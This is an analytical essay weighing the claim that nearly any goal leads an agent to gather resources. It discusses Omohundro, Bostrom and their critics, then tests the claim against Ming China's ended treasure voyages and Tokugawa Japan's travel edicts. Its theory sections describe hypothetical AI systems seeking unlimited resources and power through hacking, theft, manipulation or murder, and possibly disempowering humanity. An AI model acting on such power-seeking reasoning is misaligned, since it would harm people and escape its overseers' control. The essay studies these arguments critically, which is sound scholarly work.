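# Societies that stopped expanding as evidence on whether nearly any goal leads to gathering resources

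## What does the claim that nearly any goal leads to gathering resources say?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. An agent is anything that chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a state or perhaps a machine. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. If a woman saves money to visit her sister in Lisbon, the visit is her final goal and the savings are an instrumental one. Her neighbour wants to learn the cello, and the man across the road wants to feed stray cats. Their final goals differ, but all three people have a use for money, so a stranger who didn't know their goals could still guess that each would pick up a banknote lying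 on the pavement.

The thesis matters most in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Alignment theorists fear that a machine with a dull, harmless-looking goal would gather resources and power (the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes) in pursuing it, at people's expense. The reasoning does not depend on the agent being a machine, so it should also hold for groups of people. Yet several capable groups in history seem to have stopped gathering more resources.

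The thesis that nearly any goal leads to gathering resources can mean several claims of very different strength, and whether any of the following groups is a real exception depends on which claim is meant. Ming China sent seven fleets into the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433 and then sent no more. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan, forbade their subjects to travel abroad in the 1630s and soon limited European trade to a single Dutch post at Nagasaki. The Amish, a Christian people of North America, live within one of the world's richest economies but mostly refuse to own cars or connect their homes to the public electricity grid. Christian monks and friars, from the Benedictines of the sixth century to the Franciscans of the thirteenth, have vowed to own nothing personally.

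### A drive to acquire resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro disputed the idea that an AI system with a harmless goal will be harmless. His example was a robot built to play chess. He presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence.

In a ten-minute talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The argument does not depend on what the goal is or on whether the system uses neural networks, theorem provers or something else. Doing anything takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). For almost all goals, having more of these lets the system do more of what it is trying to do. A system that picks its actions by their effect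 on its goal will therefore pick some that bring in more resources. The definition gives it no reason to care whether it hurts others in the process.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) extended the example of the chess robot. The robot needs computing power, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so an innocent goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It does better to get resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. It therefore has a reason to explore, including in space, where most resources are. If someone else already holds what it needs, it has a reason to get it by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. Omohundro separated this drive to acquire resources from a second drive, to get more out of the resources a system already has. A country that stops taking new land and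 grows more rice on the land it has therefore still fits his account, because it has moved from the first drive to the second.

Omohundro used "drive" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Something in a system's goals or surroundings may cancel the tendency, so he did not argue that every system will grab whatever it can reach. His own remedies were to build machines with cooperative goals and to set up laws and enforcement around them. He also did not mean a psychological urge of the kind that willpower sometimes resists, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took up the argument a few years later, disliked the term because it suggests one. Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet filing taxes is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, since it averts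 trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the resource drive to advice: if more resources would help you play better chess, you should try to get more resources. Omohundro extended the drives to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria, and this is the basis for testing the thesis on whole societies. He exempted a few goals that he called "perverse", such as the goal of turning yourself off, and thought them irrelevant to most real systems. His claim differs slightly between the two papers. The 2016 paper gives advice about what an agent *should* do given its goal, while the 2007 paper predicts what advanced systems *will* do, and much of the later argument is about that difference.

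### Why a singleton would keep going

Bostrom named instrumental convergence, and critics still start from his definition. He had first argued that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a mind of almost any ability could have almost any aim, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If that is right, we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence, but convergence makes its behavior somewhat predictable. By his definition, some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, across many kinds of final goals and circumstances, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Just before the definition, he wrote "almost any intelligent agent" rather than "many". He discussed five such values: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better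 thinking, better technology, and resources.

Bostrom begins his discussion of resources with people, who try to get enough to meet their biological needs and usually go on to seek far more. He attributes part of this to comfort and convenience, and a great deal to the social aims of gaining status, mates, friends and influence. Less often, people want wealth for altruistic ends or for an expensive private project.

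Bostrom called it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a superintelligence with no society to impress would stop gathering resources once it had enough computing power to run its own mind and a pleasant virtual world. He gave two reasons.

How useful resources are depends on the technology available. A medieval king could do little with a barren asteroid, but an agent with mature technology could turn raw matter and energy into almost anything it valued. It could run its own mind faster and for longer, or create more lives, physical or simulated. It could also build backups and outer defences, which are useful whatever it values. Projects like these could easily use up the resources of more than one planet.

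The other concerns how little effort expansion would take. Bostrom imagined von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. An agent that could build a working probe would need to launch only one, and its copies could spread across a large part of the observable universe if nobody else lived there. With so little effort required, even a marginal benefit would justify continuing. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest distant stars, because it could use the resources to build computers that work out better uses for the planet and to strengthen the defences around it. Each addition would help less than the one before but would also take less effort to acquire, so the process might continue indefinitely. Bostrom thought an agent might keep expanding even if its goal were as small as making 32 paperclips.

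Bostrom argues that an agent that discounts the future would still have reason to keep expanding, because the discount shrinks the value of the resources a launch uses as well as those it brings in. Suppose an agent values things less the later they come, by a constant factor *d* for each year of delay. If a probe launched in year *t* uses resources worth *C* and brings in resources worth *V*, the launch is worth *d*<sup>*t*</sup> × (*V* − *C*) from today's standpoint, leaving aside a constant correction for the time between launch and harvest. The discount will eventually outrun the growth of the agent's territory, which is limited by the speed of light. But *d*<sup>*t*</sup> always stays positive, so if a launch is worth making now, the same launch would also be worth making in a hundred million years.

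From this Bostrom concluded that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligent *singleton* to seek unlimited resources. A singleton is his word for an agent that has no serious rivals and can set policy for the whole world. He pictured its infrastructure spreading in a sphere from the home planet, at some fraction of the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe put everything else out of reach.

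He acknowledged that the conclusion depends on an agent having suitable technology and no competitors of similar power. Agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily, or to turn generic matter into something useful, "may often find it not cost-effective" to use what they have to get more. The same may be true of agents with competitors of similar power. A latecomer, for instance, may find that others have already secured everything within reach. He added that when an agent is unsure whether it has powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate its decision in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

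None of the four societies met either condition. The Ming court, for example, had to crew, provision and repair its fleet for every voyage, and its ships could not build more ships. Bostrom's argument is therefore consistent with a fifteenth-century empire that stopped expanding. The four cases could count only against a broader thesis than the one he defended.

### Four claims under one name

Bostrom's definition uses the word "implying" to join a claim about what would help an agent to a claim about what agents will do. David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of the case for AI catastrophe, separates the two in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that several values would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent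 agents would be likely to pursue several such values. Thorstad observes that many later statements of the thesis give only the first claim, then assume or argue that the second follows.

Applied to resources, Goal Realization becomes the *incentive claim* that more resources would help with most final goals. Goal Pursuit becomes the *pursuit claim* that most capable agents will in fact seek more resources. The match is close but not exact, because a wide range of goals may not include most goals.

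Thorstad disputes the step from having an incentive to gather resources to actually pursuing them. An incentive comes from a single goal considered on its own, but an agent usually has several goals and will not sacrifice all the rest to one. He writes that money would help with many of his aims, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might sometimes compromise these values, but he would not abandon them, even for a large gain.

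The third and strongest claim, the *unlimited claim*, is that most capable agents will seek resources without any stopping point. Bostrom's definition does not include this claim. He reached something like it only for a superintelligent singleton, which has no rivals and can send out probes using few resources, so extending it to capable agents in general requires a further argument.

The unlimited claim differs from the strongest claim in Thorstad's paper, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. That claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad argues that the case for AI catastrophe depends on it. It concerns harm to humans, whereas the unlimited claim concerns whether the agent ever stops. Either could be true without the other. A machine might seize control of the Earth and never expand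 beyond it, or it might harvest empty galaxies forever and leave the Earth to its inhabitants. Bostrom feared that in practice the two would go together, since an agent seeking unlimited resources would often also have reason to remove potential threats. Still, evidence that a society reached a point of "enough" bears on the unlimited claim and hardly affects Thorstad's, because an agent can do terrible damage before it has enough.

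The *selection claim* is instead that competition removes or absorbs groups that do not expand, whatever their goals. It could be true even if most groups were content with what they had. Suppose that nine monasteries in a valley want no more land and the tenth buys fields whenever a neighbour is short of money. Two centuries later, a traveller may find only the tenth, now very large, and wrongly conclude that most monasteries want more land.

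Omohundro's talk makes a weaker, related claim, that markets and natural selection push agents towards consistent behaviour. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and use up its money, and rivals can profit from its confusion. This pressure towards rationality leads to expansion only for agents whose goals expansion would serve. Omohundro also noted that economics and evolution act only on weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting. A group without dangerous neighbours might therefore go a long time before anyone punished it for not expanding. Bostrom's remark about equal rivals goes against the selection claim, since he gives competition as a reason why expanding may not be worthwhile.

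### The objection from human restraint

Thorstad's most telling evidence comes from ordinary life. Most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, as he does when he hopes to be paid every month. Far fewer seek great power in ways that seriously harm others, and "precious few pursue global power". Most people hold back partly because they expect to fail, but he thinks that most normal people also find the prospect of ruling the world "rather unappealing".

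The objection deserves more weight than its light tone suggests. Humans are the capable agents we have by far the most evidence about. Their final goals differ enormously, and control over everyone else would help with a great many of them. A composer could fill every concert hall, and a conservationist could save every forest. If usefulness were enough to produce pursuit, wanting to rule the world should be nearly as common as wanting a higher salary, but it is very rare. Bostrom argued that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons, but even a child can see the advantages of supreme power, and nearly everyone still declines to pursue it. So the inference from incentive to unbounded pursuit fails in the one population that anyone has been able to observe, and a person who expects it to hold for unfamiliar minds needs to explain why they would be different.

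Omohundro explained human restraint by pointing out that people have other values besides their narrow goals and live under laws. He cited estimates that sociopaths make up 4 per cent of the population, 20 per cent of prisoners and more than half of those convicted of serious crimes, and he thought that a chess robot with a simple goal would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". On this reading, human restraint is the counteracting force his definition allows for, and a machine might lack it. Thorstad agrees that machines may have somewhat wrong goals, such as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. But he thinks nobody has shown that their goals will be so wrong that they would accept the ruin of humanity in order to gain power. Both trace restraint to what an agent values. They disagree about what future machines will value, and the examples of shoguns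 and friars provide little evidence about that.

Historical groups do help with a weakness in the evidence from individuals. Hardly anyone who refrains from seeking world power has ever had the chance, so it is hard to tell whether they didn't want it or just lacked the opportunity. A government with a treasury and an ocean-going fleet had at least some opportunity.

History may also limit how loosely the phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" can be used. Read loosely, it protects the thesis from every counterexample, because any group that stops expanding can be said to have counteracted the drive. But if the tendency is real, holding it back should take effort, and we should find rules against acquiring things, penalties for breaking them, members who leave or cheat, and leaders who complain about it. A group that stayed small for generations with none of these would be hard to reconcile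 with a standing tendency to grow.

### What would count against each claim

The incentive, pursuit and unlimited claims are about "most" goals or "most" agents, so a single exception doesn't refute any of them. It can still show that this kind of exception occurs outside thought experiments.

The exceptions to the incentive claim are goals that more resources would not serve. Some are satiable, meaning that an agent can meet them in full or that extra resources soon add almost nothing. Resources would undermine others, as wealth would undermine the goal of living in poverty. Omohundro set self-defeating goals aside as irrelevant to most real systems, but a religious order that lasted for centuries under a vow of poverty would be a real system with something close to such a goal.

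Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concluded that there is some truth in calling power a convergent goal, but that this may predict little, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by the power they give without substantive knowledge of its final goals. For example, a court that can afford either warships or frontier garrisons would gain power from either, but which gives it more depends on what it wants to do. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which again distinguishes Bostrom's singleton from any society in the historical record.

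The pursuit claim is hard to test. A counterexample would be a group that had a use for more resources and could have got them without excessive effort or risk, but did not. Identifying one requires a full account of what the group was gathering at the time, because people who give up ships may be clearing farmland, and people who refuse cars may be buying land for their children. If so, they are still acquiring resources, only of a different kind, and are not counterexamples.

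An agent is evidence against the claim that nearly any goal leads to gathering resources without limit if it reaches some level, could easily gather more, and stays where it is. It has to stay there for a long time, because people living through a thirty-year pause can't tell it from a permanent stop. If gathering more would have been hard, stopping shows only that the agent could work out that it wasn't worth it.

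A counterexample to the selection claim would be a group that does not expand but survives with expanding rivals within reach. The example is less convincing if a larger power protects the group. The Amish, for instance, live under the laws and military protection of a far larger state, so their survival is weaker evidence about competition than an independent country's would be.

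## Why did Ming China end its treasure voyages, and did it stop expanding?

The Ming dynasty ruled China from 1368 to 1644. Its third ruler, the Yongle emperor, took the throne from his nephew in 1402 after a civil war, and by 1403 he was ordering hundreds of ships. Six of the seven great fleets sailed during his reign and the last during his grandson's. Zheng He, a Muslim from Yunnan in the far southwest, commanded them. Ming soldiers had captured him as a boy when they conquered the region, and he became a eunuch in the household of the future Yongle emperor. The seventh fleet returned in 1433. The court soon banned building deep-sea ships and never sent another great fleet into the Indian Ocean.

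The Ming court ended the voyages even though it had ships, charts and experienced crews, and no rival navy stood in its way. But the fleets may have used up more than they brought in, in which case ending them saved resources. The court may also have moved its men and money into some other kind of expansion. Either possibility would weaken this case as a counterexample to the claim that most capable agents will seek more resources.

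### Ships, men and routes

The first three voyages, between 1405 and 1411, ran from the coast of Fujian past Vietnam, Java and Sumatra to the port of Calicut in southwest India. The fourth went on to Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, and the last three sent ships to Arabia and East Africa. The crews waited for the winter monsoon to carry them out and the summer monsoon to carry them home, so a voyage usually took about two years. Merchants had sailed most of these routes for centuries.

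The historian Geoff Wade's *The Zheng He Voyages* (2004) puts the fleets at 50 to 250 ships, with 27,000 to 30,000 people on the largest missions. By comparison, the Dutch East India Company sent 181 ships to Asia in its first eighteen years.

Historians disagree about how big the ships were. The official history of the Ming, completed under a later dynasty in 1739, gives the largest as 44 *zhang* long and 18 wide, or 447 by 183 feet. Sally Church's *Zheng He* (2017) examined whether ships of that size were plausible, relying mainly on sources from before 1597 because other scholars had come to suspect that the official figures originated in a novel from that year. Edward Dreyer accepted something close to the official size in his book on the voyages, which he based on the Chinese sources. According to *China at sea*, Jonathan Mirsky's review of the book, Dreyer thought each armada had more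 than sixty ships of 385 to 440 feet, which he saw as huge, shallow river barges.

Evidence from Zheng He's time suggests that his ships were smaller than popular accounts claim. A temple inscription in Nanjing describes ships of about 500 tons, and a member of the seventh expedition wrote that 200 to 300 men handled a ship. An inscription in the tomb of another eunuch in the fleet mentions a larger type, which one reconstruction puts at 233 feet long. Archaeologists have found an 11-metre rudderpost at the Nanjing shipyard, but they can't determine a ship's length from its rudderpost alone. The smaller sizes are better supported, and if they are right, the fleets needed far less timber and money than the popular accounts suggest.

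### Diplomacy or empire?

The voyages extended the tribute system. Foreign rulers or their envoys came to the Chinese court, bowed to the emperor and presented local goods, and he gave them goods worth more in return. As Mirsky notes, this allowed a thinly disguised trade. It was also the only legal foreign trade, because the first Ming emperor had banned private overseas trade in 1371. Zheng He's ships carried out silk and porcelain and brought back pepper, dyewood, envoys and occasionally giraffes. Yongle also had a personal motive, since he had overthrown his nephew and homage from distant kings could help legitimize his rule.

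Dreyer concluded that the voyages' purpose was "power projection" (quoted from his book in Benjamin Armstrong, *Zheng He*, 2007). On this view, the emperor sent troops to make the states of Southeast Asia and the Indian Ocean acknowledge Chinese supremacy, and exploration was a minor motive.

Wade goes further and calls the voyages "proto maritime colonialism", meaning that a dominant sea power used force or the threat of it to control the main ports on a trade route and the waters between them, and gained politically and economically. In 1407 Zheng He's men attacked a Chinese "pirate" who held Palembang in Sumatra, and reported killing 5,000 people. The court then recognized a local Chinese leader there under a title it normally gave to rulers on its own borders. In the same year Javanese forces killed 170 of Zheng He's men, and the court demanded 60,000 ounces of gold, telling the Javanese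 king to consider what had just happened to Vietnam. In 1411 Zheng He captured the king of a Sri Lankan state and took him to Nanjing, and the Ming named a replacement. The fleets also kept fortified depots at Malacca and in northern Sumatra.

Joseph Needham, the British historian of Chinese science, had described the same fleets as "a navy paying friendly visits to foreign ports" and contrasted them with the Portuguese, who made war. That contrast now appears in many world histories, according to *The Ming Voyages*, a Wilson Quarterly summary of an article on Needham by the historian Robert Finlay. Tan Ta Sen, of the International Zheng He Society in Singapore, objects that Wade's theory contradicts the view of many scholars. Sun (2020) accepts that the fleets used force but argues that they did so to keep relations between states "harmonious", and that this was different in kind from the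 European occupation and oppression of colonies.

The two sides mostly agree about the battles but disagree about what to call them. The court's own annals record the fighting at Palembang and in Sri Lanka, so "friendly visits" is an inaccurate description. But some of Wade's evidence is weak. For massacres elsewhere he draws on the 1597 novel, and his estimate that about 26,000 of 28,000 men were military seems to rest on a count that includes sailors and clerks. He also says the Ming could equally be described as running a protection racket like that of the Portuguese, who sold passes to Asian merchants and charged them customs duties. Yet he cites no Ming pass or toll of that kind, and he grants that the Ming had "no real rule over a people or territory". The evidence best fits Dreyer's account, in which the fleets coerced foreign rulers mainly to win their submission rather than to tax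 or govern them.

All sides describe the voyages as an attempt to gain power, since a king who feared the next fleet was easier to direct. They disagree about what the court gave up by ending them. If Wade is right, it abandoned a network of ports that could have kept bringing in revenue. If the fleets mainly used soldiers and silk to win deference, the court gave up an expensive form of influence, and an agent intent on gathering resources might have done the same.

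### Why the voyages ended

The traditional explanation for the end of the voyages is their cost, but the surviving figures are poor. Liu Daxia, an official in the Ministry of War in the 1470s, supposedly said that the voyages had wasted several hundred thousand in money and grain and killed tens of thousands of people, and that any treasures Zheng He brought home were of no use to the state. The remark comes from a book of 1574, which gives no unit for the sum, and Liu was trying to prevent another voyage. The scholar Wang Shixing wrote in the 1590s that Zheng He had set out with more than seven million ounces of silver and returned with over one million. Both men lived long after the voyages, and their figures differ too much to average. The annals, which historians compiled from court records after each reign, are more reliable. They record 24 orders for at least 2,868 ships between 1403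 and 1419, but they don't give prices, and many of those ships were unrelated to Zheng He's voyages.

The income from the voyages is just as uncertain. Dreyer thought that they cost far more than the tribute they brought in. Others have argued that they made money, and one estimate puts the court's gross profit on reselling pepper at 700 to 1,900 per cent. That figure leaves out the cost of the ships, the soldiers and the presents for foreign kings, so it doesn't show that a voyage made money overall. Still, Dreyer and Finlay both judged that the expense had not overburdened the treasury, so cost alone does not explain the decision to end the voyages.

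Who controlled the money and goods explains more. Yongle let his eunuch commanders draw both directly from the imperial treasuries, which the ministries also relied on to run the country. The cargoes went into storehouses that eunuchs controlled, and officials needed the emperor's permission to use the goods. A voyage could therefore profit the palace while leaving the government with less for canals and famine relief. The officials became dominant in 1435, and the next year they had a eunuch in Nanjing hand over three million catties of pepper and dyewood, roughly 1,800 tonnes.

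The rivalry between officials and eunuchs also fits when the voyages stopped and resumed. In 1421 lightning burned down three new palace halls in Beijing. Yongle took the fire as a warning from Heaven and invited criticism, and his officials condemned the voyages. He suspended the voyages, jailed some of his critics, and ordered another mission early in 1424. He died that summer. His son, who owed his throne partly to the officials, cancelled the voyages in his first decree but died within a year. Yongle's grandson, the Xuande emperor, ordered the seventh voyage in 1430, soon after the death of Xia Yuanji, the finance minister who had opposed the voyages for years. In 1435 the throne passed to an eight-year-old boy, and the officials who governed for him abolished the naval command, moved its men to river transport, and had ocean-going ships dismantled or rebuilt as boats that couldn't go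 far from shore.

Some historians doubt that factional hatred explains much, because Zheng He had friends among the officials and the worst abuses by eunuchs came later. But the officials could have opposed the voyages without hating him. Finlay thought they acted more from institutional self-interest than from Confucian principle, and the quarrel over the treasury gave them a concrete interest to defend.

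Yongle's death removed the voyages' patron, but it cannot fully explain why they ended, because his grandson revived them. It mattered more that the throne passed to a boy in 1435, leaving no adult emperor to overrule the officials who opposed the voyages. When the boy grew up, he began to reopen contacts overseas, supplying ships to foreign envoys and sending a mission to Sumatra, but in 1449 the Mongols captured him in battle.

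That disaster is part of another explanation, that the northern frontier drew the court's attention away from the sea. Yongle had moved the capital from Nanjing, near the coast, to Beijing, near the Mongols. He also rebuilt the Grand Canal, so grain no longer had to reach the north by sea. Dreyer gives weight to the move, and it must have made seagoing ships seem less necessary. But Yongle fought five campaigns against the Mongols while his fleets were at sea, so a ruler could do both if he wanted to. The Mongols captured a later emperor sixteen years after the last fleet returned, so his capture can't explain why the voyages ended, though it helps to explain why nobody revived them.

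The dynasty's founder had also listed, in his *Ancestral Injunctions*, fifteen countries that his descendants must not invade, including Vietnam, Java and Siam. He argued that their land could not supply China and their people could not usefully serve it. The northern peoples were different, he warned, and needed constant watching. Yongle invaded Vietnam anyway in 1406, eight years after the founder's death. The ban restrained only emperors who already wanted to hold back, though officials could cite it as a respectable argument against one who wanted to expand.

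The best explanation combines several of these. The voyages brought the officials costs but no profits, a child on the throne let them end the program, and the Mongol threat then gave their successors a reason not to reverse the decision. None of the people involved argued that China had enough power or wealth. Liu came closest when he asked whether giraffes and gems were any use to the state, but he was objecting to the poor return on spending.

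Officials also had to work to prevent the voyages from resuming. Later emperors and eunuchs tried to restart them, and during one such attempt Liu reportedly hid or burned Zheng He's records. After 1474, according to a history textbook from Macmillan, the government broke up all its remaining ships with three or more masts for timber. Omohundro allowed that something may counteract a drive, and the officials' resistance is a clear example. It is evidence that some people in the palace still wanted more voyages and that others stood to lose from them.

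### What the court went on acquiring

The fleets were one part of a much larger expansion. In 1406 Yongle invaded Vietnam, using the killing of a claimant he was trying to install there as a pretext. According to the court annals, he mobilized 800,000 men, though the historian John Whitmore, whom Wade cites, thinks 215,000 more likely. In 1407 the Ming annexed the country as a province, and within a year they had 472 civil and military offices there. They taxed grain, took over the trade in salt, iron, gold, silver and fish, and sent 7,600 craftsmen to Nanjing. They also set up three offices to supervise sea trade, as many as in the rest of China. After a long rebellion, the Ming gave up fighting in 1427, and the province ceased to exist the following year.

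The court left Vietnam because it had tried for twenty years to hold the country and failed, not because it was satisfied. The court was still willing to send fleets abroad after the defeat, since Xuande ordered the seventh voyage only a few years later.

Expansion in the southwest lasted longer. In 1369 the dynasty's founder addressed Yunnan as a foreign country, in the same proclamation as Japan. By 1380 his court was describing it as Chinese territory since ancient times, and soon afterwards it sent in about 250,000 troops. Wade describes how the Ming absorbed the region's Tai-speaking states over the next decades. Local rulers accepted the emperor's authority under threat, and then Chinese clerks arrived to "assist" them. The court demanded silver and soldiers from these rulers and could break up their territories into smaller units. In 1397 it required one such state, Luchuan, to supply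 15,000 horses, 500 elephants and 30,000 cattle. It also set an annual levy of 6,900 ounces of silver, raised it to 18,000, and returned to the original amount when Luchuan could not pay.

The timing is the most important evidence that Ming expansion did not end with the voyages. In the 1430s and 1440s, while officials were dismantling the fleet, the court sent its largest armies against Luchuan, in the mountains of the southwest. China still holds much of the land that the Ming took in Yunnan.

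Spending in the north also grew. After 1449 the court put large sums into garrisons along the Mongol frontier, and from the 1470s it built long stretches of what is now known as the Great Wall. By the middle of the sixteenth century, Beijing was sending these garrisons roughly two million ounces of silver a year. Most of this paid for defence rather than conquest, but it still fits the thesis, because Bostrom counted outer defences among the things an agent would want resources for, whatever its goals.

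The Ming state withdrew from sea trade more than its subjects did. Officials relaxed the ban on private sailing in 1437 to let people fish, and smuggling grew under cover of fishing. The court renewed the ban in 1449 and twice more around 1460, after pirates had besieged Guangzhou, but local officials often ignored it and some joined in the trade. The court legalized private voyages in 1567, after decades of coastal raids by gangs that were largely Chinese. Zurndorfer reports in *Oceans of history, seas of change* that recent historians no longer treat 1500 to 1630 as China's "missed opportunity" at sea, because they have traced Chinese commercial networks across Southeast and Northeast Asia. In Sixth Tone's *The Forgotten Legacy of China's Greatest Explorer*, the historian Zou argues that the voyages opened an era of trade between Asia and Africa, as merchants took up the routes and techniques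 Zheng He had pioneered.

Wade believes the court kept trying to control foreign shipping until at least the mid-1440s. His evidence is a 1445 entry about three Javanese traders bound for Siam, whom the Ming captured and sent to the capital. A single arrest is weak evidence that the court had a policy of policing the seas.

China's farmland and population also grew. According to another textbook from Macmillan, the early Ming government brought millions of acres back into cultivation after the wars that ended Mongol rule, and it rebuilt canals and irrigation works. Historians estimate that the population rose from about 65 million in 1393 to 125 million in 1500 and 160 million in 1600, though these numbers are rough because later official counts missed a great many people. Farming families gained land and children, but the government had trouble taxing people it had not counted, so the growth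 added less to the treasury than one might expect.

The Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, took Beijing in 1644 and Taiwan in 1683. By 1760 they also ruled Mongolia, Tibet and what is now Xinjiang, and their empire was roughly twice the size of Ming China. Their conquests show that a Ming decision to stay within certain borders could not bind whoever ruled China next. They don't prove that the Ming also wanted to expand, because the Manchus had different ambitions and their own ties to Inner Asia.

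### Which claim the case bears on

The case barely weakens the incentive claim, that more resources would help with most final goals. The officials who ended the voyages wanted resources too, and one of their first acts was to take control of the storehouses from the eunuchs. The case is also weak evidence against the unlimited claim, that most capable agents will seek resources without any stopping point. Another voyage would have needed thousands of men and a large sum of money, and the officials who had to fund it expected no return.

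Ming China matters most as evidence on the pursuit claim. It is consistent with the claim about resources in general, because the government was still conquering land and raising revenue after 1433. It contradicts the claim only if the claim means that a capable state will keep up every kind of expansion that looks profitable once it has begun. Tarsney raised this difficulty when he argued that we often can't rank an agent's options by the power they give without knowing its goals. To predict in 1433 whether the Ming would send an eighth fleet to Africa or an army to Luchuan, an observer would have needed to know not just that they would keep seeking resources but also who controlled the storehouses.

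## What did Tokugawa Japan close off, and what did it go on acquiring?

In 1592 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who had just united Japan after more than a century of civil war, sent an army into Korea. He meant it to go on to conquer China, where he would set up "the government of our imperial city even unto all the ages". When he died in 1598, his army was stuck in a war it could not win, according to *Japan and the World, 1450-1770* (2007), a survey of Japan's foreign relations. The army soon went home. Tokugawa Ieyasu, one of the regional lords, defeated his rivals at the battle of Sekigahara in 1600 and became shogun in 1603. His family held the office for more than 250 years and never invaded Korea or China.

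The Tokugawa had some chances to expand abroad. Wars in and around China continued until the 1680s, as the Manchus replaced the Ming dynasty, and the shogunate (the shogun's government) debated several times whether to intervene but never sent an army. The war in Korea had shown how heavy the losses from an invasion could be, though, so an agent that gathered resources whenever it expected a net gain might also have stayed at home. The edicts of the 1630s are a better test of the pursuit claim, because they ended a Japanese overseas trade that had prospered for decades.

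### What the edicts prohibited

Between 1633 and 1639 the shogunate's senior councillors sent five sets of orders to the magistrates of Nagasaki, the main port for foreign ships. The 1633 orders required a licence for anyone leaving or entering Japan, according to an EBSCO reference article. *Regulating Foreign Relations* (Vaporis, 2012) gives the full text of the 1635 orders. The first three of their seventeen articles forbid Japanese ships to leave for foreign countries, forbid Japanese people to go abroad, and impose death on anyone who comes home after living overseas.

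The next few articles mostly concern Christianity, which the shogunate had banned in 1614. Officials had to search incoming ships for believers and pay a hundred pieces of silver to anyone who informed on a high-ranking priest. In the 1636 version, reproduced in the University of Pittsburgh's *Sakoku Edict*, the reward for a priest is 200 or 300 pieces.

The last nine articles of the 1635 orders regulate trade in detail, which shows that the government meant foreign trade to continue. Buyers must pay within twenty days of agreeing a price. Five licensed cities share out most of the raw silk, and no single city may buy up a whole cargo. Samurai may not buy foreign goods directly from Chinese merchants in Nagasaki.

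The travel ban applied to the shogun's own subjects. Japanese merchants had been sailing to Southeast Asia under licences stamped with the shogun's red seal, and some Japanese had settled near Manila, Hue and Phnom Penh. The edicts ended the merchants' voyages, and settlers who returned home risked execution.

Europeans lost access more gradually. The English gave up their trading post in 1623 because it made too little money, and the shogunate expelled the Spanish a year later. In 1637 farmers rebelled in Shimabara and Amakusa, two areas of western Kyushu with many Christians. After crushing the revolt, the shogunate banned Portuguese ships in 1639 and ordered officials to destroy any that came and behead everyone aboard. But Vaporis notes that the shogunate expelled the Portuguese only after the Dutch assured it that they could replace the lost trade. In 1641 the shogunate moved the Dutch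 to Dejima, an artificial island in Nagasaki harbour.

Chinese merchants also traded at Nagasaki, and three lords ran other routes out of the country. The historian Arano Yasunori named Nagasaki and these three routes the "four portals", as he recounts in *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan*. The lord of Tsushima, an island between Japan and Korea, handled relations with Korea and kept merchants in a compound at Busan. The lord of Satsuma, in southern Kyushu, dealt with the kingdom of Ryukyu, now Okinawa. The lord of Matsumae dealt with the Ainu people of Ezo, which covered most of what is now Hokkaido. Each lord held a trading monopoly in return for his services, and the shogunate sometimes reprimanded them when trade was slack.

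Trade with Korea and China grew after the Portuguese left. Most of the ships at Nagasaki had been Chinese, about 20 or 30 of them, but more than a hundred Chinese ships came in 1685, after China's new rulers relaxed their own coastal restrictions. The shogunate then set quotas, and in 1715 it limited imports to what Japan could pay for. Japan's mines were running out while demand for metal at home was rising, and officials worried about how much silver and copper was leaving the country. Trade therefore fell later mostly because of a shortage of exports rather than the edicts.

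### A name from 1801

The American historian Ronald Toby did the most to change how English-speaking scholars see this policy. In *State and Diplomacy in Early Modern Japan* (1984), he argued that Japan was much less isolated than people supposed, and that the shoguns used foreign policy to protect the country and to establish their right to rule it. In an obituary, *Ronald P. Toby* (2025), Shimizu singles out his finding that the shogunate kept up an active network for gathering information from abroad. Toby also wrote that Japan "remained integrated into the East Asian region to a significant degree" (quoted in Wigen, *Japanese Perspectives on the Time/Space of 'Early Modernity'*, 2000).

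Diplomacy supports his view. Korea sent twelve missions to the shoguns between 1607 and 1811, and Ryukyu sent eighteen between 1634 and 1850. A lord who watched such envoys parade through Edo (now Tokyo), the shogun's capital, could see that foreign kings recognized the Tokugawa.

The phrase "closed country", *sakoku* in Japanese, comes from a translation finished in 1801, long after the edicts. Engelbert Kaempfer, a German doctor who worked at Dejima from 1690 to 1692, had written an essay arguing that Japan did well to keep itself shut. The National Diet Library's *Study of Japan by Foreigners Coming to Japan* describes how Shizuki Tadao, a Nagasaki interpreter, translated it from a Dutch edition as *Sakoku-ron*, or "discussion of the closed country".

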